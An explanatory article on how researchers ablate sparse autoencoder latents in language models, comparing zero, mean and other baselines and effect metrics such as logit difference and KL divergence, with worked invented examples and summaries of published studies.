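# Ablation baselines and effect metrics for testing sparse autoencoder features

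## What does it mean to remove a feature and measure the effect?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a language model to rewrite each state as a sum of many simpler parts, called features or latents. Many latents activate on something a person can recognise, such as a bridge, a bug in code or text in Arabic. This doesn't show that the model uses them, so researchers usually test a latent by changing it. They replace its value while the model is running, let the rest of the computation proceed, and compare the output with that of an unmodified run. If the replacement removes the information the latent carried, the procedure is called an ablation. The replacement value is the baseline, and the number that summarises the change in the output is the effect metric. The result depends on the experimenter's choice of both.

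To learn what a latent does in a model, it is better to intervene on it than to observe when it fires. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found a latent that fires on popular tourist attractions such as the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa and the Sistine Chapel. In principle, a latent could fire reliably on such things and have no function in the model. An appendix to the 2026 edition of *Scaling Monosemanticity* compares how strongly latents fired on two prompts with how much ablating them changed the output, and the correlation was only about 0.12.

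In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example in which Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method ranked latents by how their activations were associated with the output. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed the probability. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, although the change to the internal state was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates that a latent's rank can differ from its effect but does not measure how often this happens.

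### The internal state and its parts

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at each position, which token comes next. Its raw output is a list of scores, one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Writing ℓ(t) for the logit of token t, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(ℓ(t)) / Σ exp(ℓ(u)), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

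Only the differences between logits matter here. Adding 1 to all of them leaves every probability where it was.

Between the input and the logits, the model keeps a vector for each token, called the internal state, or "residual stream" in the research literature. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum. It starts as a vector that stands for the token itself, each layer adds its own output, and a final linear map converts the total into logits. Attention heads inside the layers move information from one token's state to another's. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. This additive structure makes ablation practical, because an experimenter can subtract one part of the sum partway through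 the model and let the later layers work on what is left.

The sparse autoencoder supplies the parts. For the internal state x at one token and one layer, it gives the decomposition

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b + ε.

Here zᵢ is the activation of latent i, a non-negative number that is zero for nearly all latents on any one token. The vector dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, which is the same for every input. The vector b is a constant, and ε is the error term, the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In the standard design, the autoencoder computes each activation as a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant, and sets negative results to zero. Training penalises both a bad reconstruction and a large total of activations, and the second penalty keeps most activations at zero.

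The largest autoencoder of Templeton and colleagues has about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 fire on an average token. Its reconstruction explains at least 65% of the variance of the internal state, leaving up to 35% in the error term. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found errors of 1 to 15% of the variance in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model.

The scale of an activation is partly a convention. Only the product of the activation z and the decoder direction d enters the internal state, so halving every activation of a latent and doubling the length of its decoder direction would leave that state unchanged. Researchers usually fix the scale by giving all decoder directions length one, or by multiplying the length into the activation. An activation of 4 is therefore meaningful within one autoencoder but may not mean the same thing in another.

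### One edit, different baselines

Suppose an experimenter wants a latent to have the value r in place of its present activation z. The term zd in the sum becomes rd, and all the other terms stay as they were. Subtracting the old sum from the new one cancels everything except that term, so the edited state is

x′ = x + (r − z) d.

All the common interventions on a single latent are this one edit, and they differ only in r.

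| Intervention | Replacement value r |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the latent's average activation over a stated set of texts |
| Resample ablation | its activation on another, randomly drawn input |
| Counterfactual patching | its activation on a matched prompt that differs in one chosen respect |
| Clamping | a chosen value, whatever the input |

Guo and colleagues write zero and mean ablation this way, and their mathematical results hold for any edit along one decoder direction. Less common interventions can be written the same way. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a paper on models that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements, multiplies the activation by a factor α, so that r = αz. A factor of 0 is zero ablation, a factor between 0 and 1 weakens the latent, and a factor above 1 amplifies it. r can also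 be negative, although a standard autoencoder would never produce a negative value. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports clamping latents below zero, which adds a negative multiple of the decoder direction.

The formula also shows that the size of an intervention depends on z as much as on r. Zero-ablating a latent that is inactive on a prompt changes nothing, since r and z are both 0, while clamping that latent to a high value is a large edit. The same ablation rule therefore changes the internal state by different amounts on different prompts.

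When several latents change together, their edits add up. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) removed whole sets of latents whose activations are higher on more story-like text. The sets ranged from 695 latents in GPT-2 Small to 2,529 in Gemma-2-2B.

The error term ε normally stays in place, so that the edit to the latent is the only change. *Scaling Monosemanticity* splits x into reconstruction and error, alters one latent in the reconstruction and leaves the error alone. Liu and colleagues subtract zd from the original state, which is equivalent. If the experimenter passed on the reconstruction without its error, the model would lose ε along with the latent, and the two effects could not be separated. Marks and colleagues found that removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted Pythia-70M.

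### Where to make the edit

A latent has a separate activation at every token, so an experimenter must also decide which positions to edit. The edit can apply to one position (such as the last token of the prompt or the name of a landmark), a chosen group of positions, or all of them, including the tokens the model generates. *Scaling Monosemanticity* edits every position, while Liu and colleagues skip only the first. The special token there has extreme internal values and later tokens attend to it heavily, and they argue that the measured effect of ablating it would mainly reflect damage to that mechanism.

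Editing a latent only at the last token can miss its effect entirely, even though the prediction of interest is made there. Guo and colleagues used gradients to estimate the effect of zeroing each of several hundred latents at every position but the first, and compared this with a prediction based on the last position alone. In GPT-2 and two Gemma models, roughly a third of the latents they examined had a noticeable estimated effect where the last-position prediction was zero or close to it. Almost all of these latents were inactive on the last token, so zeroing them there would have changed nothing. They fired earlier in the prompt, and attention presumably carried their effect forward.

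For this reason, Marks and colleagues treat a latent at a particular position as its own unit. They keep positions separate when their prompts share a template, because corresponding positions then play the same role. For free text, they sum the effects over positions.

### Measuring the change

Marks and colleagues define the effect of an intervention as a metric's value after the edit minus its value before. Researchers in this field mostly use three metrics.

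- Logit difference: LD = ℓ(correct) − ℓ(wrong), where the experimenter names one wrong answer in advance.
- Probability: p(correct) = exp(ℓ(correct)) / Σ exp(ℓ(u)).
- KL divergence: KL = Σ p(t) · ln( p(t) / q(t) ), where p is the clean distribution, q is the distribution after the edit, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

For logit difference and probability, the experimenter computes the metric on the clean run and on the edited run, and the effect is the change, which can be positive or negative. KL divergence directly compares the output distributions of the two runs, and is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise.

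Published work also uses similar measures. Guo and colleagues take the logarithm of the answer's probability. Liu and colleagues use the prediction loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. Marks and colleagues subtract the log-probability of one verb form from that of another, which equals the logit difference because the softmax denominator is the same for both and cancels.

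### An invented example

This invented example is small enough to work through the arithmetic by hand. The tourist-attraction latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is a rough real counterpart to the latent used here. The prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and a latent labelled "European landmark" has activation 4 on this prompt. The vocabulary has three tokens, and the latent contributes to two of them.

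| Token | Clean logit | Clean probability | Added to the logit by each unit of the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | 0.844 | 0.5 |
| Rome | 1 | 0.114 | 0.2 |
| other | 0 | 0.042 | 0 |

For any replacement value r, the logit of Paris becomes 3 + 0.5(r − 4), the logit of Rome becomes 1 + 0.2(r − 4), and the third stays at 0. The latent raises both cities' logits relative to everything else, Paris's more than Rome's, as one might expect of a latent that marks European landmarks in general.

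The straight lines are the main simplification. In a real model, the effect on a logit need not be proportional to r − z, because later layers can respond nonlinearly to the edit. Guo and colleagues tested a straight-line prediction by adding multiples of a latent's decoder direction to the internal state. When the addition was as large as the latent's highest observed activation, the prediction had the right sign in nearly all cases. At five times that size, it was off by more than half in most cases.

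### What an effect can be evidence for

A measured effect describes only what one specified edit does on one set of prompts. Guo and colleagues limit their claims to this, and treat whether a latent is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour as a broader question. Most people who run such tests want to draw a broader conclusion, and they can easily move from one conclusion to another that the test did not address.

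One possible claim is that the model needs the latent to produce a behaviour on a given prompt. To test this, the experimenter starts from a prompt on which the behaviour occurs, removes the latent's information and checks whether the model does worse. Liu and colleagues ran this kind of test in their study of story-like text. Removing their selected latents raised the prediction loss more on texts that human readers had rated as more story-like. The correlations were 0.83 to 0.86 in the three models, compared with at most 0.07 for random sets of the same size. They note that this evidence concerns each set as a whole, so any single latent in it might be dispensable.

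A different claim is that the latent is enough to produce the behaviour. To test this, the experimenter starts from a prompt on which the behaviour is absent and activates the latent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a latent that fires on functions that add numbers. The researchers gave Claude 3 Sonnet a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and clamped the latent at five times its highest observed activation. The model then answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. The latent was enough given that prompt, which already supplied a function, two numbers and a question about the output.

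Neither of these claims implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show why in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, using two hypothetical circuits. Their guide covers model components in general, but the reasoning also applies to latents. If the output requires both A and B, removing either one breaks the behaviour, but supplying only one to a prompt that lacks both doesn't restore it. If either A or B is enough, supplying one restores the behaviour, and removing only one has no effect. So when an ablation leaves the output unchanged, the latent may have no effect on it, or another part of the model may be doing the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite backup attention heads, which take over when an experimenter disables the heads that normally do a task, as a real example of the second circuit.

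The remaining claim is that the latent distinguishes this prompt from another. Marks and colleagues compare "The teacher" with "The teachers" and look for the latents that shift the model between "is" and "are". This kind of test finds only what differs between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, replacing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" identifies components that deal with the particular leader, but misses any that establish that the answer should be a country.

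If a latent has the same activation on both prompts, then r equals z in the edit formula, so the edit and its effect are both zero, however much the model relies on the latent. For example, the invented "European landmark" latent could well fire as strongly on the Colosseum as on the Eiffel Tower. Patching in its value from a Colosseum prompt would then change nothing, even though the latent adds 2 to the logit of Paris.

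## What does setting a feature to zero test?

Zero ablation detects the contribution that the Colosseum patch misses. With r = 0, the activation of the invented "European landmark" latent drops from 4 to 0. The logit of Paris falls from 3 to 3 + 0.5 × (0 − 4) = 1, the logit of Rome falls from 1 to 0.2, and the third token stays at 0.

| | Paris logit | Rome logit | Logit difference | Probability of Paris | KL divergence from the clean run |
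|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.844 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.550 | 0.206 |

On this prompt, the latent accounts for 1.2 of the 2 points of logit difference. That number measures the loss of the latent's information only if an activation of zero means the latent is absent.

### Why zero suits a latent better than a neuron

Mueller (2024) notes in a footnote to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers generally regard zero ablation as unprincipled, except for units whose default value is 0, such as those in sparse autoencoders. The footnote doesn't spell out the reasoning, but it is easy to infer. Nothing in a language model's training makes zero a special output for a neuron or an attention head. A head might add roughly the same large vector on every text, and later layers would have adapted to it. Setting the head's output to zero removes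 this constant vector along with the part that varies, so the resulting damage may have little to do with the information the head carries.

Training makes zero a special value for a latent. The standard sparse autoencoder is trained with a penalty proportional to each latent's activation, so most latents are zero on most tokens. The model's later layers therefore routinely process internal states to which any given latent contributes nothing.

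Setting a feature to zero also leaves the experimenter no edit strength to tune. The edit becomes x′ = x − zd, which subtracts exactly what the latent added. Li (2026) chose ablation for this reason in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, a study of vision encoders (models that turn images into vectors). The result doesn't depend on the scale of the activations either, since the edit involves only the product zd.

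After the edit, the internal state can still have a component along the decoder direction d, because the edit leaves the other latents and the error term in place. Other latents can have decoder directions that partly overlap with d, and the error term can have a component along it too.

### A latent that is already off

Zeroing a latent that is silent on a prompt changes nothing, so an effect of 0 there is no evidence about what the latent does when it fires. Suppose the invented autoencoder also had an "Italian landmark" latent, silent on the Eiffel Tower prompt. Zeroing it would give an effect of exactly 0, even though it might well push the model towards Rome if it did fire there.

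Mueller recommends both ablating a unit where it is active and injecting a high activation where it is not. A unit counts as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or if injecting it produces the behaviour. Zero ablation tests only the effect of removal, and only on prompts where the latent fires.

### When zero is not the off state

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma-2-2B, in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. Most of those that fire on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions. Each pair describes a single line, with one latent covering each half. If their directions are d and −d and their activations are z₁ and z₂, the pair adds (z₁ − z₂)d to the internal state. Zeroing whichever latent is active moves the state to the midpoint of the line.

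The meaning of the midpoint depends on what the line encodes. For one pair in layer 12, one latent fired on the part of a document that gave facts about a casino, and its partner fired on the part about the search for a buyer. A point halfway between two topics could plausibly be neutral. A neutral value is harder to define for position in a text, because every token has a position. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that in autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, one of the two densest latents always fires more strongly later in the text and is active on about 40% of tokens. Zeroing that latent near the end of a document presumably gives the later layers a state typical of an earlier position, so the model would be working with wrong information about position rather than none.

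The OpenAI researchers conjecture that the less active latent in an opposite pair has no meaning of its own and only cancels spurious activations of its partner. If so, zeroing it would let those activations through. Sun and colleagues argue instead that dense latents reflect something real in the model. When they removed the space that these latents span and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, almost no dense latents appeared. This is good evidence that dense latents are not merely a training artefact, but it does not show what each member of a pair does. In one test, they avoided this problem by setting the state's whole component along a decoder direction to a constant, which removes the contributions of both members together.

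A latent can also be rare in general text and still fire on every prompt of a task, as the "European landmark" latent would on a list of questions about European landmarks. The model has processed other texts with the latent off, but not questions of this kind. In this case, zero ablation measures everything the latent adds, including the part that is the same on every prompt. That constant part may strongly affect the model's answers, but it cannot explain why the model answers Paris on one prompt and Rome on another. Replacing the activation with its average over the task would keep the constant part.

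### Latents that cancel each other

Zeroing one latent can even add something to the internal state that was not there before. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) traced many of the largest zero-ablation effects to such additions. Language models produce a few extremely large internal values at a few positions, often the first token. These values can cause up to 99.9% of the internal state's variance to lie along one direction, v.

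An autoencoder can reproduce a state av with a single latent that points along v, or equally well with two latents that each point partly along v and partly to the side, if the sideways parts cancel. In Delisle and Tan's two-latent construction, both decoder directions have length one and make an angle θ with v, and both latents have activation a / (2 cos θ). The squared errors after zeroing are as follows.

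| Latents set to zero | Total squared error | Part of the error outside v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One | a² / (4 cos² θ) | a² tan² θ / 4 |
| Both | a² | 0 |

At an angle of 80 degrees, zeroing one latent causes an error of about 8.3a², while zeroing both causes an error of a². Nearly all of the larger error comes from the sideways part of the surviving latent, which the zeroed latent had cancelled. An experimenter who ran only the single ablation would conclude that the latent was very important.

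Trained autoencoders show the same pattern. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan zeroed the 50 latents with the largest individual effects, one at a time. The increases in prediction loss added up to 5.50 nats, the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms. Removing only the part of each latent outside v gave a total of 5.07 nats, and removing only the part along v gave 0.28. When they removed all 50 latents together, the parts outside v accounted for 1.98 nats and the parts along v for 4.43. Since the latents are the same in both cases, much of the individual damage must come from broken cancellation.

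The effect on a ranking can be large. In GPT-2, setting each of the 50 top-ranked latents to zero raised the loss by 0.097 nats on average. After Delisle and Tan excluded every latent with more than a slight alignment to v, the average for the new top 50 was 0.013 nats. About 47 of the original 50 also had no close counterpart in an autoencoder trained from another random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Mean ablation gave similarly unstable rankings.

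This problem was severe for designs such as TopK, which limit how many latents can fire on a token but not how strongly. A penalty on total activation discourages cancelling pairs, because at 80 degrees the pair needs nearly six times as much activation as a single aligned latent. In Delisle and Tan's comparison, autoencoders with the standard penalty had reproducible top latents in every model, and the two Gemma-2 models did not show the problem under any design. The experiments measured each ablation inside the autoencoder's reconstruction, without the error term, so the sizes may not carry over exactly to the edit x − zd.

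Leaving the first token unedited helps in some models. Excluding it reduces the share of variance along v from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share remains at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Even without such cancellation, a zero-ablation effect may be specific to one autoencoder. Li trained several autoencoders on the same layer of a vision encoder, paired each latent with its closest match from another seed, and ablated the two separately. Li counted an effect as carried over if the two output changes differed by at most half the size of the original change. Across three settings, between 12% and 70% of pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches. The percentages may differ for language models, but a close match between decoder directions clearly does not guarantee the same ablation effect.

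### Setting many latents to zero

When either of two latents is enough for a behaviour, ablating them one at a time can miss both, which is a good reason to ablate several together. Mueller argues that some search over sets is probably necessary for this reason. He concedes, though, that nobody had yet found a clear case of such simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, where contributions are more often additive.

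The argument for setting latents to zero weakens as more of them are zeroed together. Each latent may be off on most tokens, but hundreds of latents that normally fire together may never all be off at once. In the extreme case, zeroing every latent leaves only the constant b and the error term, a state that ordinary text would hardly ever produce.

Zeroing as few as ten latents can change an output in the opposite direction from a linear prediction. Guo and colleagues zeroed two sets of ten in Gemma-2-9B on the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is". Summing the linear predictions for each latent suggested that both ablations would make "Italian" more likely, but its probability fell from 0.622 to 0.562 for one set and to 0.593 for the other. When they zeroed two latents one at a time on the same prompt, the effects were close to the predictions. The result for the sets comes from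 one chosen prompt, and on two others the set predictions had the right sign.

### One latent, many prompts

The rest of Guo and colleagues' study is mostly about single latents and what determines the average effect of zeroing one. They used one autoencoder each for GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with between 16,384 and 131,072 latents. Their eleven tasks include naming capitals, languages, birthplaces and occupations, giving antonyms and last letters, working out from context which person receives an object, and simple arithmetic. They used a statistical method to select latents for each task based on the latents' activations on 7,063 prompts, and measured effects on 1,755 other prompts. The effect metric was the log-probability of the correct answer, rescaled within each task.

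For a small edit, the change in the output is approximately the size of the edit times a slope. Let s be the amount by which the answer's log-probability would rise for each unit added to the latent's activation. Zeroing the latent changes its activation by −z, so the approximate effect on one prompt is −zs. The average over prompts splits into two terms:

−mean(zs) = −mean(z) × mean(s) − cov(z, s).

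The mean-activation term, −mean(z) × mean(s), is the effect predicted from the latent's average activation and the model's average sensitivity to it. The covariance term, −cov(z, s), corrects this prediction, since the model may be more or less sensitive to the latent on the prompts where it fires. If a latent acts at several positions, both terms are sums over positions.

The correction can reverse the sign of the estimated effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose a latent has activation 4 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest, and the slope is −1 where it fires and +1 elsewhere. Zeroing the latent changes only the prompts where it fires, and it helps there, so the approximate average effect is +0.4. The average activation is 0.4 and the average slope is 0.8, so the mean-activation term is −0.32, which wrongly suggests that zeroing hurts the answer. The covariance term accounts for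 the difference of 0.72. Latents that fire rarely are especially prone to this discrepancy because their activations vary so much relative to their average.

Guo and colleagues found that the covariance term was often the larger of the two, and sometimes reversed the sign.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation: covariance term larger | 52% | 34% | 39% | 17% |
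| Zero ablation: covariance term reverses the sign | 26% | 17% | 18% | 4% |
| Mean ablation: covariance term larger | 52% | 42% | 39% | 22% |
| Mean ablation: covariance term reverses the sign | 20% | 20% | 19% | 13% |

Each percentage is a share of estimates, each for one latent on one task. Zero ablation had 46 estimates in GPT-2, 230 and 457 in the Gemma models, and only 23 in Llama, so the Llama figures are rough. A few tasks strongly influence GPT-2's 52%, which falls to 32% when tasks are weighted equally. Many individual covariance terms are too noisy to distinguish from zero. After a correction for multiple tests, 24 of 46 were distinguishable from zero in GPT-2, but only 58 of 447 in Gemma-2-9B.

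The percentages in the table also depend on which latents were selected, and other selections could give quite different ones. In a separate analysis, Guo and colleagues took latents that often fire on the last token and selected among them by the strength of their statistical association with the answer. The covariance term was then larger for only 3 to 4% of the selected latents in the Gemma models.

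Mean ablation has the same covariance term as zero ablation, because replacing z with a fixed reference value instead of zero shifts the change in activation by the same amount on every prompt. Only the mean-activation term changes, and it now depends on how far the latent's average on these prompts is from the reference. The effect of mean ablation therefore still depends on which prompts the latent fires on.

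The slopes come from one backward pass per prompt and predict the effects of real ablations fairly well. When Guo and colleagues zeroed single latents and measured the actual change, each prompt's own slope correctly predicted the sign in 91 to 97% of cases with an effect. Predictions based on the statistical association between the latent and the answer had the right sign in only 17 to 35%. Most of that failure comes from the silent-latent problem, since these predictions used only the last token.

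Steering adds a fixed multiple of the decoder direction on every prompt, so its effect has no covariance term. The effect is approximately the step size times the average slope over all prompts, including those where the latent is silent. In the invented case with slopes of −1 and +1, a small step in the latent's direction would raise the average log-probability of the answer. Zeroing the latent would also raise it, which is not a contradiction because the two edits are different.

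For very small steps, Guo and colleagues' slopes predicted the effect of steering almost perfectly, with the right sign for all 380 combinations of latent and task that they tried. Ranking latents by slope to find the one with the strongest response became less reliable as the steps grew. It identified the right latent in all 28 combinations of model and task at a step of one standard deviation, in 16 when the step equalled the latent's highest observed activation, and in 5 when the step was five times that activation. Random guessing would be right in about 3.

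### What a fall in the answer leaves open

The "Turkish" example shows that a single effect reveals little about a latent's meaning. Removing the 23rd-ranked latent made "Turkish" more likely, and it also slightly raised the correct answer on two other prompts, "Arabic" from 0.448 to 0.462 for Lebanon and "Italian" from 0.622 to 0.629 for Italy. The ablation does not show why. The latent might promote a competing language or a continuation that does not name a language.

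The fall from 2 to 0.8 in the invented example also has more than one possible explanation. It shows that the latent raises Paris relative to Rome on this prompt, but the latent may not encode the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. It may encode only that the text is about a European landmark, and raise Paris more than Rome because Paris is a common answer to such questions.

A second prompt would help to tell these apart. Suppose the latent also has activation 4 on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and adds the same amounts to the logits as before: 2 to Paris and 0.8 to Rome. Rome is now the correct answer, so zeroing the latent would raise the logit difference (Rome minus Paris) by 1.2. A latent specific to the Eiffel Tower would be inactive on the Colosseum prompt, so zeroing it would change nothing. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, zeroing either latent could lower the logit difference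 by the same 1.2.

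## What changes when a feature is set to its average?

Mean ablation keeps a latent's average contribution and removes only what is specific to the prompt. The size of the removed part depends on which texts are averaged. For the hypothetical "European landmark" latent on the Eiffel Tower prompt, one set of texts gives almost the same effect as zero ablation, and another gives a tenth of that effect.

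### An average needs a named set of texts

Suppose first that the texts are a general corpus. If a latent fires on a share p of all tokens, and its average activation on those tokens is a, then

mean(z) = p × a + (1 − p) × 0 = p × a.

A latent that fires on 1% of tokens, with an average activation of 5 when it fires, has a corpus mean of 0.05. Setting it to its mean is almost the same as setting it to zero, and this is true of any latent that fires rarely. The difference is larger for dense latents. A latent that fires on 40% of tokens with the same average activation has a mean of 2, so setting it to its mean leaves it substantially active.

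Averages over a task's prompts can be very different from the corpus mean. Suppose the "European landmark" latent has a corpus mean of 0.05, and an experimenter writes ten prompts about landmarks in Paris, each ten tokens long and all on the same template. The latent fires only at the end of the landmark's name. Its activation there is 4 on nine of the prompts, including the Eiffel Tower one, and 0 on the tenth, which names an obscure building. The average at that position is 3.6, but the average over all positions is only 0.36 because the latent is inactive on the other nine tokens of each prompt. The table shows the effect of editing the latent at that position in the Eiffel Tower prompt.

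| Baseline | Replacement value | Logit difference | Change | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean run) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.844 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 0.550 |
| Corpus mean | 0.05 | 0.815 | −1.185 | 0.555 |
| Task mean, all positions | 0.36 | 0.908 | −1.092 | 0.585 |
| Task mean, this position | 3.6 | 1.88 | −0.12 | 0.824 |

The 1.2 is everything the latent adds to the logit difference, while the 0.12 is only the amount beyond what it adds on an average prompt in the set.

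*Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) draws the same distinction for attention heads. In its example, a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Zeroing the heads removes both the information about which name is right and whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Replacing their outputs with an average over prompts of the same form with random names removes only the information about which name is right. The paper therefore says, "The ablation determines the task." A reader objected that an average over web text would behave like zero here, so "mean ablation" is an incomplete description unless the dataset is named. Miller and colleagues agreed.

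The score also depends on how many texts the average is taken over. The best-known circuit for this task has a published score of 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues reproduced that score with an average over only about four prompts, and the score rose as they added more. They suspect that a noisy average pushes the model towards particular wrong names. The mean of a sparse latent should be especially hard to estimate from a small sample. If firings are independent, a latent that fires on 1% of tokens has about a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of 100 tokens, in which case its estimated mean is zero.

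### In-between values and silent latents

The average can be a value that the latent never takes. Suppose a latent has activation 4 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 0 when it is singular, in a task with equal numbers of both. Its mean is 2, which no sentence in the task produces. If a later part of the model responds only to activations above 3, setting the latent to 2 has the same effect as setting it to 0. If that part responds equally to all activations above 1, 2 has the same effect as 4, and mean ablation changes nothing on the plural sentences.

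Mean ablation also activates the latent where it was inactive. Suppose the model responds linearly to the plural latent, and each unit of activation adds 0.25 to the logit of "are" relative to "is". The logit difference (correct form minus wrong form) then changes as follows.

| | Plural subject | Singular subject | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Mean ablation | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

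Both baselines give the same average effect here, but half the damage from mean ablation occurs in sentences where the latent was not active. An experimenter who looked only at the singular sentences would see mean ablation make the model worse at choosing "is", and might wrongly conclude that the latent fires on singular subjects.

On the ten Paris prompts, the same side effect hides the latent's contribution. Mean ablation at the landmark's name lowers the logit difference by 0.12 on nine prompts. On the tenth, it raises the activation from 0 to 3.6 and the logit difference by 1.08. If the model is equally sensitive to the latent on all ten prompts, these changes cancel and the average effect is 0, whereas zero ablation gives an average of −1.08. When the mean is computed from the test prompts, the mean-activation term is always zero, so to a first approximation only the covariance term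 can produce an average effect. The plural latent has a nonzero covariance term because it pushes the model toward the right answer on plural sentences and would push it away on singular ones.

With a corpus mean of 0.05, the unwanted activation of any one latent is small. But it occurs at every edited position, and it adds up when an experimenter ablates thousands of latents together. Zero ablation would change only the few latents that were active on each token. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, setting latents to their task mean changed the internal state at the last token even when those latents never fired there.

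Using a feature's most common activation instead of its average avoids setting it to a value that never occurs. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) tested this baseline, which they call peak ablation, on neurons in attention heads. The most common activation of most sparse autoencoder latents is zero, so peak ablation would set them to zero.

### Scoring a circuit with position averages

Marks and colleagues use mean ablation to test circuits, which are small sets of latents and error terms meant to account together for a behaviour. In one task, the model has to continue a phrase such as "The athlete that the managers like" with a verb that agrees with "athlete" and not with the nearer "managers". They leave the circuit unchanged and set every other latent and error term to its average over the task's prompts. If the model still gives the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong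 one, the circuit contains most of what the task requires.

They calculate a separate average for each position of the template, so a latent that fires on the subject keeps its usual value at the subject's position and stays near zero elsewhere. A single average over all positions would lower the latent's value at the subject's position and raise it slightly everywhere else.

The scores run from 0, for a model with everything at its average, to 1, for the intact model. A model scoring 0 has information about the task but not about the particular sentence. In Pythia-70M, circuits of fewer than 100 members accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Ablating only a few members of a circuit removed the model's ability to choose the right form. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with neurons is not entirely fair, because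 a single error term can carry a lot of information. The researchers start the circuits at layer 2 because latents in earlier layers mostly respond to specific words, and words in the test prompts may not appear in the prompts that produced the circuit.

Marks and colleagues use other baselines to choose the members. For matched pairs of prompts, they estimate the effect of giving each latent its value from the other prompt. For single texts without a matched prompt, as in their work on a classifier of professions, they estimate the effect of setting each latent to zero.

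Later studies of latents differ in what they keep from this procedure. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) keeps mean ablation to score circuits of latents and of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. On data without pairs, it ranks candidates against a baseline of zero but still uses averages for the main test. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin et al., 2025) uses zero for the main test because it better suits the sparsity of latents. Its circuits in Gemma-1 2B needed about 500 members to reach an average score of 0.6. This result doesn't show how much the baseline contributed, because the model and tasks were also different.

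Choosing latents with one baseline and testing them with another can cause problems. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which follows Marks and colleagues but ablates latents to zero, notes that only latents whose activations differ between the paired inputs can receive a nonzero score during selection. If an experimenter then zeroes everything outside the circuit, this also removes latents with the same activation on both inputs, and the circuit may fail because it needs latents that the selection could not have found.

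Miller and colleagues found a case of this in tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. An earlier study had defined the correct connections by zero ablation but searched for them with resample ablation, and its three search algorithms did fairly poorly. Some of the information the programs needed was the same in every input, so resampling never changed it. When Miller and colleagues also used resampling to define the correct connections, and had every algorithm ablate connections, all three recovered the correct circuits perfectly. These experiments ablated connections between parts of a transformer, but the explanation isn't specific to connections.

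### Why "is Python" latents drop out

Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025) exclude constant latents on purpose in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*. They placed only four sparse autoencoders in the model, about ten layers apart, and trained an algorithm to select a small set of latents at each position of a template. They set the remaining latents to their averages for that position. In one task, the model reads a short Python dictionary of names and ages and a request for one name's entry. The next token should be the first digit of an age if the name is in the dictionary, or "Traceback", the start of Python's error message, if it is missing.

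Mean ablation limits a circuit to what changes between the examples of a task. A latent that marks the text as Python has the same value on every prompt, so setting it to its average does nothing. Under zero ablation, the circuit would have to include this latent and every other one that the task requires, including many that don't interest the researchers. Caples gave this explanation when a reader asked how zero ablation would change the results, but didn't give a figure for it.

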